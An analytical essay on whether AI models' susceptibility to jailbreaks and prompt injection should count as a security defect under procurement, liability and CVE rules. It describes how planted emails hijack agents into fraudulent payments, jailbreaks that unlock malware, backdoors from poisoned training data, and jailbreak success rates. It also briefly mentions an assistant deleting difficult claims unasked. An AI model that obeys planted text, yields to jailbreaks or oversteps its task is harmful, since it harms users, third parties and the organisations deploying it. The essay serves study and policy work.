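# Should persuadability count as a security defect in procurement and liability law?

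## What it means to talk a model into harm

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is persuadable to the extent that ordinary language can lead it into acts that its developer or deployer meant it to refuse. The language may come from the user, or from a stranger who has left it where the model will read it. Neither needs to break into a computer or know how to program. Public bodies now buy such models, companies build products on them, and courts will have to decide who pays when one does damage. The legal and technical categories these institutions rely on were developed for hardware with secret functions and software with coding mistakes, and how far persuadability fits them is an open question. The question became practical in 2026. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the Trump administration ordered the American developer Anthropic to pull its latest models over concerns that users could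 coax them into revealing security flaws in software.

### Models and the firms around them

Programmers write the instructions that an ordinary program follows, but developers produce a general-purpose AI model by training it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they first expose a network of simple processing units to billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound, and adjust the connections between the units when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months. People or automated checks then score the model's outputs, and further training pushes it towards the kind that score well. The finished model can summarise a letter, translate it, write computer code or operate other software. The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) defines such a model by this range of abilities. It "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct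 tasks competently, and can go into many different products.

A model's refusals come from the same training. A model that refuses to pay strangers does so because its developer used examples to encourage that tendency, not because a line of code forbids the payments. The developer can test the tendency but cannot look it up in the code. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in their update on safeguards, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, that developers still find it hard to specify the behaviour they want precisely enough for models to show it reliably in every situation.

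A model is only one part of an AI product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other components. The model and the product often come from different firms, as when one company sells a customer service chatbot that runs on another company's model. The developer makes the model, the integrator builds a product on it, and the deployer runs the product. A single company can hold all three roles. The AI Act calls the integrator a "downstream provider" and the developer a "provider", though "provider" also covers anyone who markets a finished AI system under their own name.

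### One stream of text

A model deployed in a product receives text from several sources together. The integrator writes standing instructions, called a system prompt, the user types a request, and the surrounding software may add an email or web page that the task requires. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe this input as a single continuous stream of tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. Developers label parts of the stream by source and train models to give the system prompt priority over the user, and to treat a web page as information rather than instructions. Ye and colleagues measured how several models represent these roles internally and found that the style of a text affects that representation more than its label does. The models largely represent text that sounds like the user as the user's, even when its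 label marks it as outside material.

Older software had a related weakness that was easier to fix. Websites keep their records in databases and query them in a language called SQL. In the 1990s attackers discovered that they could type a fragment of SQL into a web form and the database would run it as a command. Engineers fixed this with parameterised queries, which set the structure of the command before the visitor's text arrives, so the database can treat that text only as data. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls the flaw in language models similar, because there too data and instructions share a channel. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) groups both flaws with the buffer overflows of the 1990s, but lists the fix for prompt injection as "open". A database can separate code from data because SQL has a grammar that distinguishes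 them, which natural language lacks.

David C, technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is dangerous because it encourages developers to expect a similar fix. In his view, a language model has neither data nor instructions and only predicts the next token from the text so far. Those who draw the comparison identify the same cause but differ with him over how much hope it leaves for a fix. The evidence so far favours the more pessimistic view. OpenAI has commercial reasons to be optimistic, yet it wrote in December 2025 that this kind of attack, like scams on the web, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved" (Fortune, 2025).

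*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 paper, points out that hostile data can steer a model even if the model obeys no outsider's instructions. For example, an email that gives no orders but states a false fact can still lead to a wrong payment.

### What the safeguards do

Safeguards are the measures that developers and deployers take to stop harmful use of a model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* leaves out protection against theft of the model itself, which is a matter of ordinary computer security. To see the layers of safeguards, suppose a user asks for a program that will encrypt a victim's files for ransom.

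The first defense is refusal training. The developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests, and also stages attacks on it and trains it to resist them, so the model declines when asked plainly. The second defense is a classifier, a separate AI system that inspects requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic's account of the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes: prohibited uses such as malware, two grades of work that can serve both attackers and defenders, and benign uses such as fixing known flaws. The boundary between harmful and harmless requests is not clean, so the company sets it to block some harmless requests as well, which it calls a safety margin.

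Access limits determine who may make the request. The AI Security Institute's *Safeguards Analysis* gives the example of vetted users who receive a more advanced or less restricted system. Afterwards, the firm monitors use by reviewing its records, and can close an account or fix a weakness that someone has found. Bengio and colleagues compare the full set of safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but together stop more than any one slice would. This works only if the holes fall in different places, and NIST warns that a detection system built on a language model may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards.

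Refusal training and classifiers both depend on recognising harm in words. An integrator can also add limits that no wording can change, such as a fixed ceiling on any payment. David C relays a rule for designing these limits: while a model is processing a stranger's email, it should have only the powers one would give the stranger.

### Two kinds of persuader

"Persuasion" accurately describes this method, without implying that the model has beliefs or feelings. Lennart Meincke of Wharton's Generative AI Labs and his co-authors held 126,000 conversations with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Knowledge at Wharton reports that tactics familiar from human psychology, such as appeals to authority or to what other people do, made the models more likely to comply with requests they should have rejected. The researchers call this weakness "parahuman".

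In a jailbreak, the user persuades the model, through the wording of a request, to do what its safeguards should block. The user gets what they wanted, and the harm often falls on someone else. Jailbreaks range from narrow ones, which unlock a single behaviour, to universal ones, which unlock a wide class of behaviours. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, with this breadth as one of four factors.

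In a prompt injection, an outsider plants text in material that the model reads, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares this to phishing, in which fraudulent emails trick people into giving away passwords. The victim is often the user. NIST uses the term more broadly, to include "direct" prompt injection, where the user writes the text. The narrower sense is more useful for legal purposes because responsibility depends a good deal on who did the persuading.

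Prompt injection has also become more like ordinary deceit. Early examples were blunt commands on a web page, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). One from 2025 looks like office correspondence, with a friendly follow-up about a restructuring, a list of tasks, and an assurance that the assistant has full authority to carry them out. Filtering out such a message amounts to detecting a lie, often without the context. OpenAI therefore recommends treating the model like a customer service employee who can issue refunds. An employer expects some customers to fool that employee, and limits how much the employee can give away.

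### Four cases at a benefits agency

In a hypothetical case, a public agency that pays housing benefit uses an assistant to read claimants' email, look up their records and make payments. A developer trained the underlying model. An integrator wrote the system prompt, connected the model to the mailbox and the payment system, and sold the assistant to the agency, which is the deployer. The agency's caseworkers are the users.

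In case A, an insider at the developer has slipped documents into the training data so that the model approves any claim containing a certain rare phrase. An accomplice later emails the phrase, and a payment goes out. This is a backdoor, a hidden function deliberately put into a product to subvert it later. Planting one may take little effort. Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that as few as 250 malicious documents could make a model produce unwanted outputs in response to specific prompts.

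In Case B, an attacker reaches the payment records through a bug that the integrator's programmer introduced in the code that handles attachments. The model is not involved. Once somebody finds the bug, the integrator can fix it and close that particular route.

In case C, an outsider emails the agency in the tone of a colleague, saying that a payment went astray, that a supervisor has approved a replacement, and that the money should go to a new account. The assistant pays. The agency's bank statement looks exactly as it would in case A, but nobody planted anything, and a hundred differently worded emails might have worked as well. An investigator who had only the correspondence could confuse the two cases, especially since a planted phrase can itself work as a universal jailbreak, as NIST observes. Unlike case B, case C has no faulty lines to rewrite. The assistant acted on a plausible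 email, as the agency bought it to do with honest ones.

In case D, a caseworker with a valid login talks the assistant into writing malware and uses it to wreck a stranger's computer. No intruder has entered the agency's systems, and the agency may lose nothing. Only cases C and D involve persuadability, C through prompt injection and D through a jailbreak.

An assistant can cause harm without anyone persuading it to. It may misread a figure and overpay a claimant, which is plain error. Or, when told to clear a backlog, it may delete the difficult claims, although nobody asked for that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies unreliability and loss of control as malfunctions, separate from malicious use. In cases C and D, by contrast, someone wanted the harmful act and used words to get the assistant to do it.

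### What follows from calling something a defect

The consequences of a security defect depend on the legal setting. Under procurement law, a public buyer may be able to reject a product with a recognised security defect or, in serious cases, exclude its supplier. Under liability law, a defect can shift the cost of an injury from the injured person to the firm that made or sold the product. In certification, an evaluator who finds a defect in a security function can withhold a certificate that the vendor needs to sell to certain buyers. Under disclosure rules, a researcher who finds a defect may have a recognised route for reporting it privately, and the maker may have a duty to repair it or warn customers.

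The people who wrote these rules had failures like A and B in mind. For C and D, either classification causes problems. If persuadability is a defect, then on present knowledge every general-purpose model probably has it to some degree, and a rule barring defective products would, read literally, bar them all. If it is not a defect, then unless another rule protects them, the agency bears the loss in case C and the stranger can seek compensation only from the caseworker in case D, while the developer and the integrator have one less reason to spend money on resistance. The answer may also differ between procurement and liability law, because a procurement officer is choosing what to buy next year, while a court is deciding who pays for an injury that has already happened.

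## How often persuasion works and what it costs to resist it

Researchers have found wording that persuades almost every general-purpose model they have attacked, but success rates vary between models from under 1 percent to nearly 100 percent, and the effort required varies from ten minutes to many hours. A buyer or court claimant who wants to argue that a particular model is unusually weak needs these figures and has to check what each test counted as a success.

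### Ordinary persuasion

The psychologist Robert Cialdini described principles by which people persuade one another, and he later helped test them on AI models. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) applied them in 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Compliance with a request the model should have refused rose from 33.4 to 72.1 percent. The team now treats that study as preliminary because a larger, more rigorous one has followed.

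In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked three newer models that reason before they answer (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) for help making six regulated substances. For each of seven persuasion principles, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length and tone that did not. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Overall compliance was 35.3 percent with the control prompts and 51.3 percent with the persuasive ones. It rose in all 21 pairings of model and principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19. The most effective principle raised compliance from 47 to 83 percent, while one of the least effective raised it from 19 to 26. The overall rise was smaller than in the first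 study, which the team finds unsurprising because that study used a smaller model that did not reason first and made an easier request, to insult the user.

Because the control prompts match so closely, the 16-point rise is good evidence of what persuasion adds to a plain request. The 35 percent figure does not show how often these models help with drug synthesis in general, because the researchers deliberately picked substances on which the models neither always refused nor always complied. The study also does not show what a determined attacker could achieve, because it used fixed prompts that nobody reworded after a refusal.

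### Comparing one model with another

To compare products, a buyer needs results from the same test on each. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. In one part, CAISI gave malicious instructions to agents, which are models that operate software tools on a user's behalf. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, agents that followed them sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 also answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

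CAISI made this comparison under a presidential plan that directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary presented the result as proof that American AI dominates. That framing alone is unlikely to explain a gap of this size. But TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and not through the company's own service. A company that hosts a model can add classifiers around it, but downloaded weights come without them. Hosting does not seem to have helped DeepSeek much since. The research group FAR.AI attacked a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, through the official service, and *Security Stress Test* reports success rates of 98 to 100 percent in every domain tested.

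CAISI's later reports on Chinese models mostly do not address this question. CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking for ability and censorship, and CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for ability and cost. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly examined Kimi K3 in July 2026. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, but gives no rate.

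Another Chinese model did better in the fullest recent test, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 appeared to resist for longer than other models with downloadable weights, but not as long as the closed American ones. It also refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even under the most effective public jailbreak, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved developing working exploits without any openly malicious framing. A model that refuses most openly malicious requests may therefore still readily help someone who asks neutrally.

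### Hours of expert effort

UK AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025 they had found one for every system they had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. In tests of biological misuse requests on two systems released six months apart, the first took ten minutes to jailbreak through a weakness that was already public, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new one.

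Much of this variation comes from where developers put their effort. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, and that models with downloadable weights are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. More capable models are not reliably more resistant. Across the models in one UK AISI comparison, scores on a standard test of scientific reasoning accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes the differences mainly to the work companies put into building and testing their defences. This matters for any legal standard of care because it means that resistance depends largely on what a developer chooses to spend on it.

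In 2026, UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version held. In July, FAR.AI tested what it cost to break four models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

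Hours and dollars are easier to interpret than percentages, but they measure the effort of finding a jailbreak. Copying a published one takes almost no time or money, and it works until the developer blocks it. Expert hours may also become a poor measure of effort as attackers automate the search. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

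### Planted text and agents

The nearest measurement for case C, in which an outsider's email persuades the benefits assistant to make a payment, comes from a public contest. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models with planted text. The contest staged 41 scenarios, such as an assistant sorting a user's email. In most of them, an attempt succeeded only if the agent performed the harmful act and its answer to the user showed no sign of it. Of all attempts, 8,648 (3.2 percent) succeeded. Every model failed at least once, and the rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Kimi K2 at 4.8 percent.

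These rates understate the agency's risk because they leave out harmful acts that the assistant did not conceal, and a payment to a fraudster is lost either way. With those acts included, attacks succeeded in about 16 percent of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 to 3 percent against the strongest models. But the rates also overstate the danger, because contestants could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which a stranger writing to a benefits agency would not. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their figures as an upper bound for single-exchange attacks and warn against treating them as measures of security in real deployments.

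Such a contest is more useful for ranking models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends that use because the models differed sharply and users could consider the differences when choosing one. The researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model, including Gemini 3 Pro, the successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks worked 45 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16 percent on Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5 percent on Claude Opus 4.5.

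### One percent, a hundred times

An attacker's chance of success depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate per attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1 percent success rate and 100 attempts, that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. At the contest's lowest rate, 0.5 percent, an attacker would have a better than even chance after 139 attempts. At its highest, 8.5 percent, it would take eight. Attempts often take little effort. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes UK AISI's team sending thousands of automated prompts to a model that had refused, until it complied.

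But real attempts are not independent, and the formula can err in either direction. It assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but some tasks are much harder to subvert than others. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, an average of about 324 each. If each attempt had independently had a 0.5 percent chance of success, the model would have withstood every attempt in only about seven scenarios, but it did so in 24. Contestants spread their effort unevenly, which explains part of the difference. The rest is most likely because the average combines scenarios in which the model almost never fails with others in which it fails fairly often. In the first kind, an attacker gains much less from persistence than the formula predicts.

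The formula can understate the risk from an attacker who learns, because a message that has worked once is more likely to work again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had come from, at least half worked again. The 44 attacks in their collection that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time. If a hundred agencies run assistants on the same model, one effective email may defeat many of them in the same week, and an insurer who had priced these losses as independent would be badly wrong.

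Defenders can limit how many tries an attacker gets. David C observes that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, so an organisation that logs failed actions may notice the early attempts. An agency that monitors its logs and spots a series of strange emails can block the next one.

Assuming that failures are independent can also make layered safeguards look more effective than they are. Two layers that each miss one attack in a hundred will together miss one in ten thousand if their failures are independent, but one in a hundred if the second layer misses everything the first one misses.

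### What a stricter filter costs

Suppose a developer receives a million requests, 1,000 of them malicious, and installs a filter that blocks 99 percent of the malicious ones and 2 percent of the rest.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| All requests | 20,970 | 979,030 | 1,000,000 |

The filter classifies 98 percent of requests correctly, but about 95 percent of the requests it blocks are legitimate. Legitimate requests outnumber malicious ones by 999 to 1, so wrongly refusing 2 percent of them blocks far more legitimate requests than malicious ones. The developer would have to cut the false refusal rate to about 0.1 percent for malicious requests to make up half of those blocked. The share of refusals that are mistakes also depends on who uses the product. If 100,000 of every million requests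 were malicious, the same filter would block 99,000 of them and 18,000 legitimate ones, so only about 15 percent of its refusals would be mistakes.

As a filter gets stricter, it usually blocks more legitimate requests for each additional malicious one it stops. If the developer could stop 999 malicious requests instead of 990 by blocking 3 percent of legitimate requests instead of 2, it would stop nine more malicious requests and block 9,990 more legitimate ones, or 1,110 for each additional malicious request stopped. That could be a good tradeoff if the nine sought help with a biological weapon, and a poor one if they sought insults. UK AISI suggests that misuse with few innocent counterparts may be easier to defend against because a stricter filter would block fewer legitimate requests. Cybersecurity is harder because it has many innocent counterparts, and Anthropic accepted blocking more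 legitimate requests when it gave Fable 5's classifier a safety margin.

At the benefits agency, a false refusal might hold up an email from a tenant who really has changed banks, and the tenant's rent would be late. The agency could ask a caseworker to review whatever the filter blocks. At five minutes each, reviewing 20,970 requests would take nearly 1,750 hours, roughly a year's work for one full-time employee. The agency could also set a limit outside the model, such as requiring a telephone call before paying any new account. This would inconvenience every claimant who changed banks, but it would stop the fraud in case C however well the attacker wrote.

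### Whether full resistance is possible

Some researchers argue that no amount of spending could make a model fully resistant. David C's comparison of prompt injection with SQL injection focused on the lack of a boundary between data and instructions in language models. He also likens a language model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a program with wide powers that someone with fewer powers induces to act for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for such a model. He says only that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated". His argument depends on how current models work, and would not apply to a future design that did separate instructions from data.

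*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) proves that, within its framework, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour that a model has some chance of showing. One can think of the model as a blend of two text predictors, one well behaved and one badly behaved, with almost all the weight on the first. Each sentence of a prompt shifts weight towards whichever predictor makes that sentence more likely. Suppose that the odds on the bad predictor start at one in a million, and that each sentence is twice as likely under it as under the good one. Each sentence then doubles the odds, so 20 sentences bring them to about even.

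The proof holds only if the bad behaviour still has some probability, however small, after training, and if an attacker can write a long enough prompt without a classifier or monitor intervening. It shows that a suitable prompt exists, but not that anyone could find it easily. It also covers only what the model writes, so it doesn't apply to a payment ceiling enforced by other software.

Even an assistant that read text perfectly could not tell an honest claimant from a fraudster if both sent the agency the same email and it had nothing else to go on. It would have to block both emails or let both through. Checks outside the model can help because they add information that the email lacks. For example, a call to the claimant's known number can establish whether the claimant sent it.

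None of these arguments limits how difficult an attack can become. One of UK AISI's two systems took experts about 40 times as much effort to break as the other, though both could be broken. The institute argues that such a delay is valuable in itself because it gives others time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. SQL injection is a less reassuring precedent on timing. According to David C, the attacks peaked only around 2010, long after attackers discovered the flaw, even though it had a complete remedy.

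Some developers could therefore already meet a rule that required a certain level of difficulty, but nobody knows how to build a model that resists perfectly. American product liability law usually requires a claimant to show a reasonable alternative design, which need not be perfect, and a rival model that is much harder to break is an obvious candidate. The claimant would also need to know how many legitimate requests the rival refuses, since a model that refused everything would come first in all of these tests.

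## Whether persuadability is a "vulnerability" under existing definitions

Resistance to persuasion is a matter of degree, but a flaw either meets a definition of "vulnerability" or does not. Prompt injection usually meets the definitions that American and European institutions use. Jailbreaks are harder to classify because several of these definitions concern the security of computer systems, while a model's refusals often protect people who have never used it. A flaw that qualifies must also be located in somebody's product. The developer has to deal with flaws in the model, and the integrator has to deal with flaws in the assistant built around it.

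### Four definitions

Congress's definition is in section 650 of title 6 of the U.S. Code, *Definitions* (2024). It applies to the laws on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), so it does not settle a contract dispute or an injury claim, although a judge or contract drafter may borrow it. NIST's online glossary entry, *vulnerability*, collects definitions from federal standards and guidance.

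The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program is a voluntary international catalogue that gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier, so that vendors, researchers and customers know they are discussing the same one. The organisations that assign these identifiers, many of them software vendors, follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software, and its *Article 3 Definitions* (2024) defines the Act's terms.

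| Definition | What can be weak | What the weakness must allow |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Code | Any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure | The defeat of a security control |
| NIST | An information system, its security procedures, internal controls or implementation | Exploitation or triggering by a threat source |
| CVE Program | A product | Harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability; violation of an explicit or implicit security policy |
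| European Union | A product with digital elements | Exploitation by a cyber threat |

A model's openness to persuasion easily meets the criteria in the middle column. "Any attribute" is very broad, and the European definition covers a susceptibility as well as a weakness or flaw. None of the four definitions requires a coding mistake or a known remedy. Under the CVE rules, an authority should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists.

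A model that acts on a fraudulent email is software, so its gullibility can be a security vulnerability under the American statute. An employee who believes the same email is neither hardware nor software, so the employee's gullibility does not qualify unless it reflects a bad procedure. Congress dealt with deceived employees elsewhere in the section, where "cyber threat indicators" include ways of getting a legitimate user to unwittingly help defeat a security control.

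The European definition of a "product with digital elements" includes software components that a firm places on the market separately, which seems to cover a model that an integrator buys and installs. It is less clear whether the definition covers a model that stays on the developer's servers. Such a model counts as part of the integrator's product if the integrator designed the software or someone else designed it under the integrator's responsibility. An integrator that rents access to a finished model may meet neither condition.

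### The planted email

In case C, an outsider's email persuades the benefits assistant to send money to a new account. For the assistant's persuadability to count as a vulnerability under the American statute, that email must defeat a security control. U.S. Code section 650 defines security controls as management, operational and technical controls against unauthorised efforts to harm the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an information system or its information. The agency requires a supervisor to approve replacement payments, and the assistant's standing instructions and account permissions are meant to enforce that rule. The email defeated this control because a stranger with no account, simply by writing that a supervisor had approved the payment, got a false entry into the records and so harmed their integrity.

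The other definitions lead to the same result. The outsider is a threat source, the payment records have lost their integrity, and an attacker has gained access to a function that should have been closed to him. The CVE Program gives increased attacker access as an example of a security impact.

The American test becomes less clear if the agency had no controls of its own. Suppose it had no approval rule and the integrator let the assistant pay anyone who gave a plausible reason. The only control left would be the developer's training, which teaches the model to treat an email as information rather than as instructions. An email that gives orders would defeat that control, but one that only states a false fact would not, because the model would be using it as information, as the developer intended. The CVE definition handles this case better because it covers implicit security policies, so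 the agency would not need to have written down that strangers may not direct its payments.

CVE-2024-3303 shows how an ordinary prompt injection meets these tests. GitLab sells a platform on which programmers store code and track tasks, called issues, some of which are private. According to the CVE record, reproduced in GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The issue's private status was an explicit policy of GitLab's customers, and the attack violated that policy and breached confidentiality. The record gives a severity score of 6.4 out of 10 and credits the finder. The copy kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, includes CISA's assessment that the technical impact was "total" but that nobody was known to have exploited the flaw.

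The record lists the affected product as GitLab's enterprise edition, from version 16.0 up to the fixed releases 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2, but does not list a model. A customer could therefore handle the flaw like any other bug, by checking the version number and installing an update. The update closed one route to private issues, but it presumably did not make the underlying model less likely to follow planted text in another product.

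The benefits assistant could have a similar record, with a fixed version that asks a caseworker to confirm every new account. But if the integrator built it for this agency alone, the CVE rules advise against assigning an identifier, because the product was never publicly available, so other customers would have no use for the warning. A missing CVE identifier is therefore poor evidence that a product has no vulnerability.

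### What a refusal protects

The caseworker's malware in case D wrecks a stranger's computer but leaves the agency's records and the developer's servers intact. If a security control has to protect the system it runs on, then the refusal the caseworker overcame was not a security control, and the jailbreak did not defeat anything the American statute covers.

The statute can also be read more broadly, because Congress wrote "an information system" without requiring that the control belong to that system. The stranger's computer is an information system, the malware is an unauthorised effort to damage it, and the developer trained the model to refuse partly to prevent such efforts. On this reading, the refusal is a security control and the jailbreak defeated it.

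Even the wider reading would not cover a case where the caseworker asked for a poison recipe and used it on someone, because the harm would be to a person rather than an information system. The same jailbreak might unlock both requests, yet only the malware request would involve a security control. A universal jailbreak avoids this inconsistency because the statute covers any attribute that "could" help defeat a control. If a prompt unlocks malware along with everything else, the model's weakness to it qualifies whatever a particular user asks for.

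If read too broadly, the statute would make every text editor a vulnerability. Malware can defeat a victim's antivirus program, so any software that helps people write malware arguably "facilitates" the defeat of a security control. The wider reading can avoid this result by covering only software whose maker installed a control against the harm in question, which text editors lack. But then, awkwardly, a developer that never trained its model to refuse malware requests would have no control to defeat and so no vulnerability.

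An exclusion in the same section supports the narrower reading. Congress left out of "cybersecurity threat" any action that solely involves breaking consumer terms of service or a consumer licence. A user who coaxes insults from a chatbot may have only broken the developer's rules, in which case the action is not a cybersecurity threat. The caseworker did much more, and an agency employee may not be a consumer. Still, the exclusion suggests that Congress did not want breaking a vendor's rules of use to count as a security matter merely because software enforces those rules.

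Case D fits the NIST glossary more easily. The main definition requires only a weakness in a system or its internal controls that a threat source could exploit, and does not list what an attacker must harm. A refusal that a user can get past by rewording the request is such a weakness. CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, also quotes a NIST definition that includes a weakness subject to "misuse", which describes what the caseworker did. A contract that adopted either definition unchanged would probably cover jailbreaks, even if the parties had not considered them.

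The EU's Cyber Resilience Act uses the definition of "cyber threat" in the 2019 Cybersecurity Act, which refers to harm to network and information systems, their users and other persons. The malware in case D meets this definition because it harms both a computer and its owner. A poison recipe harms only a person, so it would meet the definition only if a court decided that harm to any one of the three was enough.

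### Imperfect filters in the CVE rules

The CVE definition joins its two parts with a semicolon, and it is unclear whether a flaw must satisfy both. It is also unclear whether a developer's ban on writing malware is a "security policy", since the developer might equally call it a usage policy. The CVE Program's rule 4.1.6 bears more directly on jailbreaks. Under this rule, the ability to get past an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw.

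The classifiers around a model are imperfect detectors of this kind. If a classifier checked only the first page of each request, anyone could hide a malicious request on the second, and that would be a specific flaw in the implementation. If an attacker got past it with an elaborate story after hours of work, the weakness should not receive an identifier under the rule. The other exception, for fundamental ineffectiveness, could cover a model's refusals if they almost always fail. An authority could reasonably apply it to DeepSeek's R1-0528, whose refusals rarely held under a common jailbreak in CAISI's test, but would have trouble applying it to the American models in the same comparison.

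The rule is a recommendation that requires judgment to apply. When an authority cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should assign an identifier so that people can discuss the problem. This favours the researcher who reports a jailbreak, but two large vendors have already decided, in their own policies, to exclude most jailbreaks.

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) treats injected text as a vulnerability only if it substantially changes what the model does, for example by setting it a different task. Planting irrelevant information does not qualify. Severity is higher if the manipulated response reaches other users or feeds into decisions about them, as in case C. If only the attacker sees the response, the flaw is out of scope. Case D appears to be out of scope for that reason, although a stranger lost a computer.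 The classification takes into account who receives the model's response, but not what the recipient then does with it.

OpenAI's policy on assigning CVE identifiers (2025) explicitly excludes jailbreaks and "policy bypasses." It calls them "AI model safety vulnerabilities" but directs reports of them to another channel, outside the security process that usually applies to vulnerabilities. OpenAI also generally assigns no identifiers for problems on its own servers, which would exclude most flaws in a hosted model anyway. Other vendors make a similar distinction. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that prompt injection was in scope at 71 percent of vendors and jailbreaking at 27 percent.

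### Model or application

The GitLab record attributes the flaw to the application, and NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that this should be the general practice. It describes a model as a file of numbers that turns inputs into outputs, and argues that the model still works as trained during a jailbreak. On this account, the failure is in the application, which did not detect or limit the hostile request. NVIDIA, a chip company that also publishes models, would give a model a CVE identifier only after asking whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that an identifier would help users fix it. It expects the answer to both questions to be no in almost every case.

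NVIDIA makes an exception for deliberately poisoned training data, as in case A. A particular set of model weights then contains something that others do not, and users can identify that set and stop using it. The CVE Program similarly allows, but does not require, its authorities to treat a backdoored product as a vulnerability.

Parts of NVIDIA's argument are weak. NVIDIA describes the CVE definition as requiring harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, but leaves out the part about security policies. Its point that the model behaves as trained also proves little, since a program with a bug runs exactly as written. The developer intended the model to refuse, and it did not. The prompt injections that Dziemian and colleagues reran worked far more often on some models than on others, so a buyer could learn something useful from a notice about one weak model.

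But NVIDIA is right that CVE identifiers work best for flaws that a customer can find and remove. On present evidence, a notice that some wording will persuade a given model would apply to nearly every model in the catalogue. The CVE rules forbid authorities to decide based only on the type of technology, so they cannot refuse an identifier just because the product is a model, but they might be able to refuse one because there is no separate, identifiable flaw.

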